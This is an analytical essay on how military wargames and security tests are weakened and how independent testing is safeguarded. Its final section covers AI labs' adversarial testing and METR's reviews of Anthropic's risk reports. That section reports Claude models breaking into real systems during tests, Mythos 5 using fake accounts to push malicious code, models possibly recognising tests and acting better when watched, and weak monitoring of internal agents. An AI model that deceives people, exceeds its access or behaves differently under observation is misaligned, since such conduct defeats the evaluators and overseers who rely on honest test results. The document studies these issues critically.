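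Thompson's article, published a few months later, makes both positions look too confident. He writes that a fleet that hits 70 per cent of incoming targets in an exercise will not necessarily do so in a war, because some artificial conditions make the defence easier and others make it harder. Nobody knew how to correct for them. For example, Blue has the advantage of knowing exactly how many submarines the enemy has. But it may never learn that an undetected missile has struck, so it keeps its radars off when a real explosion would have made it turn them on. The exercise could therefore show whether Orange had carried out successful attacks under the rules, which was Knuth's narrower claim, but not whether carriers would survive a war with the Soviet Union. Thompson thinks careful analysis is well suited to correcting mistakes about what happened in an exercise, but secrecy prevented outsiders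 from checking what had happened.

### Career pressure, sunk cost and sponsor control

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014), a research professor at the Naval War College, blames three groups for spoiling wargames: the game director's own superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative force changes on a major game while it was under way, over the director's objections. The analysts could no longer compare play before and after the changes, and lost information that the sponsor needed.

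He also applies research on scientific fraud to wargames. In nearly all known cases of fraud, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expected to repeat an experiment exactly. Wargames can meet all three conditions. The comparison is suggestive but does not prove much, because plenty of honest scientists also believe in a theory and worry about their careers. Showing that career pressure leads to rigging would require comparing how common that pressure is in rigged and honest games.

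The historical cases give mixed support to the idea that officers hold back because they fear punishment. Such fear explains Schlieffen's caution with Wilhelm II and the Chinese officers' reluctance to beat a well-connected unit. But Bell, who lost his fleet in Millennium Challenge, became a four-star general soon afterwards. He told Zenko that his superiors must have decided he had learned something from the beating. Knuth was a lieutenant commander when he criticised the Navy, and G2mil's *Is the US Navy Overrated?* thanks him as a retired captain in the Naval Reserve, two ranks higher. Neither promotion shows that candour was safe, since Knuth might have done better by keeping quiet. They do suggest that punishment can be milder than officers fear, but an officer who expects to suffer for a defeat will behave in much the same way even if he is wrong.

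Sunk cost means the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Millennium Challenge is a weaker example than its expense suggests. Kernan restored the fleet because he had the troops for only a short time, and that reason would have been just as good if the preparations had cost nothing. The decision to hold the exercise at all, while many participants were preparing for a real war, is a better hint of sunk cost. Kernan told Rumsfeld afterwards that "if national priorities change, you have to be willing to scrub it". But Congress had ordered the exercise, so Kernan was not free to drop it.

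Spending also doesn't predict which tests people weaken. The Emperor's map games and the Midway game cost very little compared with the large exercises at Zhurihe, where the home side lost repeatedly. Attachment to a plan seems to matter more. Yamamoto had fought for the Midway operation, and Rumsfeld's office had staked a good deal on military transformation.

The evidence is most direct for sponsor control, though it consists of what people told GAO. Officials said some teams inside the Pentagon may be too close to the sponsor and may avoid results that would embarrass it or disappoint senior leaders. They also said contractors have a financial reason to produce the outcome a sponsor wants. Officials from one service thought contractors might design games to please the sponsor and win the next contract. Staff at one military command had wondered whether an aerospace company was using a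 wargame to promote systems it sold.

Most interviewees saw the problem in other organisations. Contractors pointed to the barriers between their wargamers and their sales staff, while the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said they could resist sponsors because they were outside the sponsors' chains of command. The college's claim is also plausible because its officials said they could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for their games, so they had less to lose by offending a sponsor than a contractor looking for its next job.

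GAO did not measure how often any of this changed a result. It recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks of the organisations that run its wargames. The Pentagon agreed in 2023 but had not updated GAO on the assessment by December 2025.

Weakening a test sometimes also hurts its sponsor. Downes-Martin saw a retired three-star officer, who was leading a team of players, redesign a game during play, which damaged the results for the four-star officer who had asked for the game. On another occasion, a sponsor's staff told him their superior's top priority, and the sponsor then flatly contradicted them. Subordinates who guess at what a sponsor wants can weaken a test that the sponsor would have preferred to leave intact. Schlieffen may have done this to Wilhelm II.

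### What an overturned failure does to a pass

How much information a sponsor loses by weakening a test depends on how much an honest test would have provided. Suppose an honest test passes 80 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Out of 200 plans, half of them sound, 80 sound plans and 20 unsound ones would pass. A pass therefore raises confidence that a plan is sound from 50 to 80 per cent.

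Now suppose the organisers overturn half of all failures, regardless of the plan's quality. Ten of the 20 sound plans that failed would pass, and so would 40 of the 80 unsound plans that failed.

| Failures overturned | Sound plans that pass | Unsound plans that pass | Chance that a passing plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Half | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
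| All | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

If the organisers overturn every failure, a pass should not change the sponsor's confidence. If they overturn half, a pass is still some evidence, but a sponsor who does not know about the interference will be 80 per cent confident when he should be 60 per cent confident. If he suspects interference, he will discount the genuine passes too.

When organisers overturn some failures, those they still report are fewer but as informative as before. If they overturn half, ten sound and 40 unsound plans are still reported as failing, so a failed plan has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, the same as in the honest test. An easy scenario, such as one with a weak enemy, makes a failure more informative. If 98 per cent of sound plans and 80 per cent of unsound ones passed, a pass would raise confidence in a plan only to about 55 per cent, but a failure would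 cut it to 9 per cent.

Officials told GAO that nobody should base a major decision on one wargame, and that games work best in a series. Repetition helps less when the organisers overturn failures. Two passes in independent tests would raise confidence in a plan to 94 per cent if no failures were overturned, but only to 69 per cent if half were. With half overturned, it would take four passes to give more confidence than one pass in a test where every failure stood. If the organisers overturned every failure, no number of passes would raise confidence.

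The calculation assumes that the umpire overturns failures without regard to the plan's quality, but a good umpire might be more selective. If he overturned the result only for sound plans that failed through bad luck, all 100 sound plans would pass along with 20 unsound ones. Then 83 per cent of the plans that passed would be sound, slightly more than in the honest test. This is the best case for an umpire like Ugaki, but he would need to know already which plans were sound, which is what the test is meant to find out.

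These figures also leave out what a failure teaches about the plan. Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at CNA, which does research for the Navy, says in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* that a loss identifies "how your systems are going to fail". An organiser who turns a loss into a win therefore discards information about what the fault is, as well as the evidence that it exists.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

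The known cases can't be used to estimate how often institutions weaken military tests. Most of them came to light because somebody had a reason to talk. Van Riper was retired, well known and angry. Moltke's widow published his letters to defend his reputation, and Hart wanted fewer large carriers. If the opposing force had been docile and the result unsurprising, nobody would have had anything to leak. Honest tests are also hard to see, because a plan that wins fairly makes a dull story. The same few scandals could have come from armed forces that rig half their tests or one in a hundred.

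The visible cases may also give a false idea of the methods, because a sunken fleet that reappears is more memorable than a scenario that never let the enemy near the fleet. Closer scrutiny also leads to more discoveries. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* links the plant's 2012 troubles to the cheating that inspectors had heard about years earlier. Y-12 may have been unusually bad, or inspectors may have looked there more often than elsewhere. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the investigators of the 2012 leak thought similar leaks might have happened undetected at other sites.

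General assessments of wargaming do not settle the question either. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) complains that many games lead to reports based on bad data and influenced by institutional and personal bias, but the complaint gives no rate and is part of an argument for a new centre. According to an article in War on the Rocks, published about five years after the Pentagon began its 2015 push for more wargames, nobody yet knew whether they were working.

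Estimating a rate would require a list of all the tests, including the uneventful ones, and a close look at a random sample. The Pentagon has no such list. GAO found that it had set up a central repository for wargames in 2015 but required entries only for games paid for by one special fund. Some wargaming officials had never heard of the repository, and some organisations didn't record their results or didn't share them. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to develop a common approach to sharing this information, but that recommendation was also still open in December 2025.

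The reactor tests of the 1990s come closest to an exception, because auditors could read a report on every test. But many of the extra guards were missing even from those reports.

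## Safeguards for independent military testing

Armed forces and legislatures have tried six safeguards: a complete record of first results, which the reactor tests of the 1990s lacked; umpires who do not answer to the plan's owner; a red team with its own superiors and protected careers; rules fixed before play; a dissenting report that reaches senior leaders unedited; and a second reader outside the organisation.

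Several of these safeguards appear in the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), which came out a year after Millennium Challenge. The board gives the US defence secretary independent advice. Its chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

### Umpires and red teams with their own superiors

Umpires who do not answer to whoever is responsible for the plan remove the doubt that surrounded Ugaki's rulings before Midway and the control group's rulings in Millennium Challenge. The observers at Fort Irwin, for example, belong to neither side.

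US law applies the same principle of independence to operational tests, the field trials that show whether a new weapon works in combat conditions. The older text of the law in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399* bars a contractor that has helped develop or build a weapon from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it. But the law also requires the weapon's own budget to cover the test, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want a smaller test. Even independent umpires in Millennium Challenge might have restored the fleet for the live landing, though with less reason to disguise it.

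A red team needs superiors of its own so that the people it criticises cannot give it orders. The longest-running example the Defense Science Board found was a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The team had steady funding and full access to submarine details, and it reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. The Navy's own submarine hunters could also use the weaknesses it found.

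A red team in the missile defence programme was independent but had no clear influence. Starting in the 1990s, groups of about six young officers and civil servants, most with recent engineering degrees, tried to defeat American missile defences without seeing any classified information. They designed countermeasures and often built them with commercial electronics and standard machine tools. Several of these countermeasures worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen of these projects, the board still could not tell whether they had much effect on the programme.

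Reporting to a separate superior does not protect a tester's career if the arrangement is temporary. Van Riper's chief of staff in Millennium Challenge was due to return to working for the chief referee. The board described the same problem in companies, where an engineer on a red team finds it hard to challenge a chief engineer he will work for again. Its remedy was "top cover", meaning support from senior leaders, but that lasts only while those leaders stay in their posts and stay interested.

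The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends forming a team for each project instead of keeping a standing one. This makes it easier to find the right experts, but serving members return to their old superiors afterwards. Retired officers such as Van Riper avoid this problem, although they may bring a long-held opinion of the plan.

### Rules, records and dissent

Fixing the rules beforehand works only if the organisers keep to them. The Defense Science Board understood that Joint Forces Command had promised some free play in Millennium Challenge and would document when and why it restricted Red. The board concluded that the event was "more demonstration than experiment". In its final report, quoted by Zenko, the command conceded that early changes to the rules had caused confusion and "potentially provided the blue team operational advantages". The command that had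 made the promise could also change the rules without anyone else's consent.

The command's representatives told the board that red teams should join earlier, before anyone had committed large sums "(and therefore egos / careers)" to a concept. Board members added that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams. Without one, the sponsor can decide afterwards what the team was supposed to be testing.

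A record of first results is safer if someone other than the plan's owner keeps it, but officials who need the record may lose access to it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. In 2025 the Pentagon stopped a support contract, and its own test officials lost access to the data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO raised the possibility of a repository run by the Pentagon. Access would then depend less on a contract, but the department whose weapons are being tested would hold the record.

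Dissent can also go unanswered after it reaches senior leaders, as Van Riper's report did. The UK Ministry of Defence advises that a red team's sponsor must be ready to act on its findings, and that the team should be fair and impersonal without avoiding "the hard truths". The Defense Science Board also wanted leaders to consider a red team's work seriously, but noted that they need not accept it. Direct access to the person in charge guarantees only that they are told about the findings.

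A second reader of the evidence is a safeguard in case the person in charge prefers not to know what it shows. In 1998 a commission created by Congress examined the same data on foreign missiles as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. The Defense Science Board thought this had perhaps influenced the missile defence programme more than any other outside review. The commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was defence secretary by the time the board reported to his department, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight, and the commission's influence does not show that its conclusions were right.

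The board warned that a red team that leaks its findings to outsiders will lose the confidence of decision-makers. An outside reader therefore needs a legal right to the findings, so that nobody has to leak them. In 1983, Congress gave itself that right for tests of new weapons.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation after complaints that the services tested their weapons inadequately and that lawmakers lacked the information to supervise them. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites two scandals, the M16 rifle's malfunctions in the Vietnam War and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office.

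The services still carry out the tests. The director monitors and reviews them, may send observers, has access to the data, and advises the defence secretary on testing budgets. The President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's approval, and must by law choose without regard to party. The President may also dismiss the director, but the dismissal would be public because the President must give both houses of Congress the reasons, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

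The office has several of the six safeguards. Its director does not answer to the officials who run the weapons programmes. Since 1994, under the statute published by GovInfo, the director has been able to give views directly to the defence secretary "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official". The director also reports to Congress every year and must submit an unclassified version alongside any classified report.

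The military services can respond to the report by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation but cannot edit it. Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report* describes an amendment that requires the director to ask the services for comments but allows the director to publish without any that arrive late. This is better than secrecy or silence because readers can see both the criticism and the reply.

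### The Bradley and the live-fire law

About three years after the office was created, a dispute over the Bradley, the US Army's armoured troop carrier, led Congress to regulate another kind of test. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who worked on testing in the defence secretary's office, wanted the army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. Firing at an empty vehicle tests its armour, but not whether the crew would survive burning fuel and exploding ammunition. Burton accused the army of arranging its early tests to make the vehicle look safer than it was.

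Congress passed the live-fire law in 1986. It requires the Pentagon to test a system equipped for combat by firing at it with the weapons an enemy would probably use, and to finish the tests before full production begins. The law specifies what testers fire and what the target contains, the two choices that had allowed favourable tests.

Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that Army officials had "allegedly misled lawmakers" about the Bradley, and that Congress made the test office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986. The 1986 date seems to merge the creation of the testing requirement with its later assignment to the office. According to the amendment history on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, Congress added live-fire testing to the duties of the office's director only in 1994. The independent office's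 duties therefore did not include these tests for the first eight years of the requirement.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Officials had a week to issue dismissal notices and end all contractor support.

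Hegseth also made Carroll Quade acting director. Quade had been the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, so he knew the work, but he came from one of the services the office oversees. The order allowed the office at most one member of the senior civil service. GAO, as quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, found that the senior civilians had put the testing office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

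The argument for speed is serious, since troops can also die when a test delays a good weapon they need. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials accepted that the cuts could bring weapons into service sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. But Warren's office complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

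Some of the posts have come back. The figures by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber group was back to nine of its ten posts, but land warfare had only five of its nineteen. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled.

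GAO reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that the office no longer oversees operational testing of the army's new rifle, the XM7. Congress created the office partly because an earlier rifle had failed in combat.

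GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The officials who assess individual weapons said they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise. They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier, to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route.

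These officials said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They had just lost many of their colleagues, so they were not neutral, but they were also best placed to see what work was going undone. If they are right, the evidence may take years to appear.

### The position in 2026

Quade wrote in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, that the office had continued "to ensure adequate testing". Congress was less confident, and in the defence act for 2026 it required the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job. The House's defence bill for 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to BillSponsor, a site that lists legislation. The reorganisation abolished those posts, along with other senior ones.

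On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and the public lost easy access to them. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Amy Henninger, by then the director, ordered the removal. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

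That danger is plausible even though every report was unclassified, because many harmless details can together reveal something sensitive. But removing the old reports does little to protect them, since any foreign government could have copied them years ago. POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August, available to anyone who knew the address, and it published its own copies. It also argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

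Congress can still read the reports, but access has ended for the journalists, researchers and voters who might notice what a busy committee overlooks. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the removal and the cuts.

### The case against independent testers

Independent testers often know less than the people they are testing. The Defense Science Board described missile defence red teams that had almost no contact with the designers and tended to have little effect on the programme. Other teams needed a constant exchange of information with the designers, which proved hard to sustain. Limited knowledge can be useful when the question is what an enemy could do without inside information. For this reason, one of the missile defence agency's teams consisted entirely of British citizens working from foreign and unclassified American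 sources. The Navy's submarine programme shows that a team can have full access and still report to someone other than the people it tests, so testers' lack of knowledge is mostly a reason to give them better access.

The objection about time and money is harder to answer. The UK Ministry of Defence says an external red team is very effective but takes time to set up and can exhaust an overstretched organisation. Its 2021 handbook therefore focuses mostly on a "red team mindset", in which staff use quick techniques to question their own plans every day. This takes little time or money and probably catches many ordinary mistakes. But it does not reduce an officer's fear of contradicting his commander, and the handbook warns that a half-hearted challenge can "instil more confidence in the plan because it has apparently been tested".

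By 2023, as well as relying on mindset, the ministry had an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge that gave the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

Outsiders may also want a spectacular victory more than a useful finding. Van Riper set out to win outright, and a red team that cares about its reputation could exploit a software flaw that would not be available to a real enemy. The handbook also warns that an unscrupulous client may use a red team for "hatchet jobs" on somebody else's plan, so a team that is independent of the plan's owner can still serve the owner's rivals. Red's attacks therefore need the same written record and outside checking as the umpires' rulings. The Defense Science Board added that a red team used too early or too harshly can kill a promising idea.

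Finally, leaders can ignore an independent team. Zenko writes that Rumsfeld and other senior officials were "unable or unwilling to hear the bad news" from Millennium Challenge. The Defense Science Board feared that a red team too far removed from decisions would become one more critic on the sidelines. It thought an organisation's culture might matter more than any other factor, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them. Culture therefore limits what rules can achieve, though a legal duty to report to Congress at least does not depend on the organisation's goodwill.

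### How little anyone has measured

Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from the experience of people who ran or served on red teams. The Navy's submarine programme lasted for decades, which shows that the Navy thought it was worth funding, but not that it made submarines safer. The Air Force's red team counted it a success when its data changed a weapons programme. That is a better measure than how long a programme lasted, but it doesn't show that the change was an improvement. The Defense Science Board also listed historical successes, such as the American wargames of the 1920s and 1930s that showed what aircraft carriers could do, but it is easy to find games that were right when choosing examples after the war.

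The test office is just as difficult to evaluate. Its reports document many faults, but nobody knows how many of them the services would have found and corrected anyway. In the 2025 cuts, about ninety programmes left the oversight list. They could be compared with the programmes that stayed, but officials did not choose them at random. The programmes that left will also have fewer independent reports on their faults, so they may look better than those that stayed.

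## Who controls adversarial testing at AI labs

The Pentagon's test office has a legal right to see the data from the armed services' trials, but outsiders who test AI models mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. In these tests, the home side is the company developing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The developer builds the model, wants to sell it, chooses the release date and usually writes the safety standard the model has to meet. US power companies are due to start running mock attacks on their own guards in 2028, but even they will have a regulator to define the threat.

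### From training to release

Testing starts while the model is in training. Staff test saved versions, called checkpoints, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or doing AI research with little human help. An internal red team tries to provoke harmful behaviour. Other staff look for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. The company compares the results with thresholds in its published safety framework, under which more capable models need stronger safeguards. It publishes a summary of the tests, called a system card, when it releases the model.

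Internal testers know the model best, but their employer controls their time and what they publish. Companies also pay outsiders to test their models, either individual specialists such as biologists or firms that build tests. OpenAI, for example, set up a Red Teaming Network in 2023. The company chooses which members work on each project and often has them sign nondisclosure agreements.

Outside testers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

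Government institutes have more freedom to disagree with the company. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models under voluntary agreements. During one British test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models could tell they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour as doubtful as the victories of the Y-12 guards who were warned in advance.

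External evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or review its safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit. Its access varies by job. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. For other models, it has had little more than the ability to run them.

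| Tester | Who sets the scope | Who decides on access | Who sets the time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The company | The company, which usually gives its own staff the most | The company | The company |
| Paid outside testers | The company, by contract | The company | The company | Usually the company |
| Government institutes | The institute, within its agreement | Mostly the company | Both, but the company sets the release date | The institute, within the agreement and secrecy rules |
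| External evaluators | Both, by negotiation | The company | Both, but the company sets the release date | The evaluator, sometimes subject to a company veto or redaction |

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week, according to *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025). One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

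OpenAI's reply could be right for some faults and wrong for others. Suppose testers need two months on average to find a particular fault, and are equally likely to find it on any day. They have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within six months but only about an 11 per cent chance within a week. To do as well in a week, they would need to work about 26 times as fast. Automation can easily provide that speed when the testers already know what to look for, but it helps much less with a fault nobody has thought of.

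METR made a similar complaint about o3 that month. It said it had tested the model for a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR more information, but METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

Anthropic's testers have also been short of time and information. Before Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic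 to be more confident.

None of these accounts shows a company shortening a test because the model was failing it. Limited testing time works more like the night hours in Millennium Challenge, when Red could not start an attack. A red team with less time finds fewer faults, and nobody has to overturn a result. METR stated the limits of its work, so readers could discount its findings accordingly. A system card that only lists the tests a model passed gives readers less information for judging the results.

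### Changes to the safety thresholds

A company that rewrites its own safety threshold may be fixing a badly drafted first attempt rather than rigging the test. The three questions about resets, which cover planning, records and claims, apply to these changes too.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the decision publicly. OpenAI published this exemption before using it, which is much better than inventing one during a launch. But a competitor's weaker safeguards could now lower the standard for an OpenAI model, regardless of what that model's own tests had found.

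The following month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by some company insiders. Anthropic listed the change publicly, and it is hard to protect a model against trusted employees. But a company that relaxes a requirement days before having to meet it should give a better explanation than one that does so a year ahead.

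A larger change came in 2026 with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin wrote that the new version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a second, weaker framework that had no binding provisions on models that only Anthropic's staff use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

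Amodei has a point, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks, and a company may find that its old threshold measures the wrong thing. However, a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and a company that can drop the promise then has not committed to much. The old text is still available, so anyone can see what changed. Anthropic can no longer cite the earlier promise as a reason to trust the company.

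Anthropic changed its thresholds again before its next assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Changing a threshold when a model may be close to it invites suspicion, although a new threshold can be clearer or stricter than the old one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

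### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews. In March 2026, it questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem (METR, 2026).

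In another review, in May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. Anthropic then planned corrections, so METR published a second review, but it kept the original on record and told readers to rely on the original.

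In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) addressed a harder question, whether misaligned models might cause a catastrophe. They described their review, published on 20 October, as relatively lightweight. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

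The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal from testers, and that severe misalignment affecting nearly everything they do is very unlikely. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations, but rates them only "somewhat likely" to work if the misalignment is pervasive. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

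Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Similarly, if mock attackers fail at a reactor because they carry too little equipment, their failure is weak evidence that the guards are effective. An argument from limited ability also becomes weaker as models improve, and in June METR could not find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks.

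They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. This is a serious criticism of a low-risk verdict. If the methods would probably have produced that verdict even when the risk was higher, it should hardly change anyone's mind, just as a pass in a wargame is no evidence when the organisers overturn every failure.

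Anthropic has systems that monitor what its models do when staff use them inside the company. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read Anthropic's report carefully would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Labs can have a good reason to withhold such examples, since details of a monitoring failure may help someone exploit it. Anthropic let METR disclose that the missing evidence was unfavourable, so readers could correct for it without the details. The public report also included some unflattering material, such as its account of AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discusses in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

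### More access and more redactions

METR's terms had already changed by the time the October review appeared. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members got company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

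In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

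Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it may even be about safety if publication would help everyone build stronger models faster. But a company protecting its business would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. METR also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

In one comparison that became public, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its work beside the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated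 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best estimate but left out how uncertain it was. Nobody can measure the speed of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Of these episodes, this one is closest to the overclaiming that followed Millennium Challenge, though on a much smaller scale. The outside reader revealed it within three months.

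### Can METR act as a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It also says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at the companies. Gyges considers this lack of independence his most serious objection. He argues that some of METR's money comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic, though he admits he cannot prove that the original donors intended METR to receive it. He gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement whenever it likes, but this is a large difference from bank supervision, which a bank cannot opt out of.

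Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has called Anthropic's case far from adequate and questioned its statement about research speed, so it does not seem afraid to criticise the company. But METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in each of at least four reviews since 2025. That could be because the risk was low each time. The harder test of its independence will come when METR thinks the risk is high and a profitable model is waiting for release.

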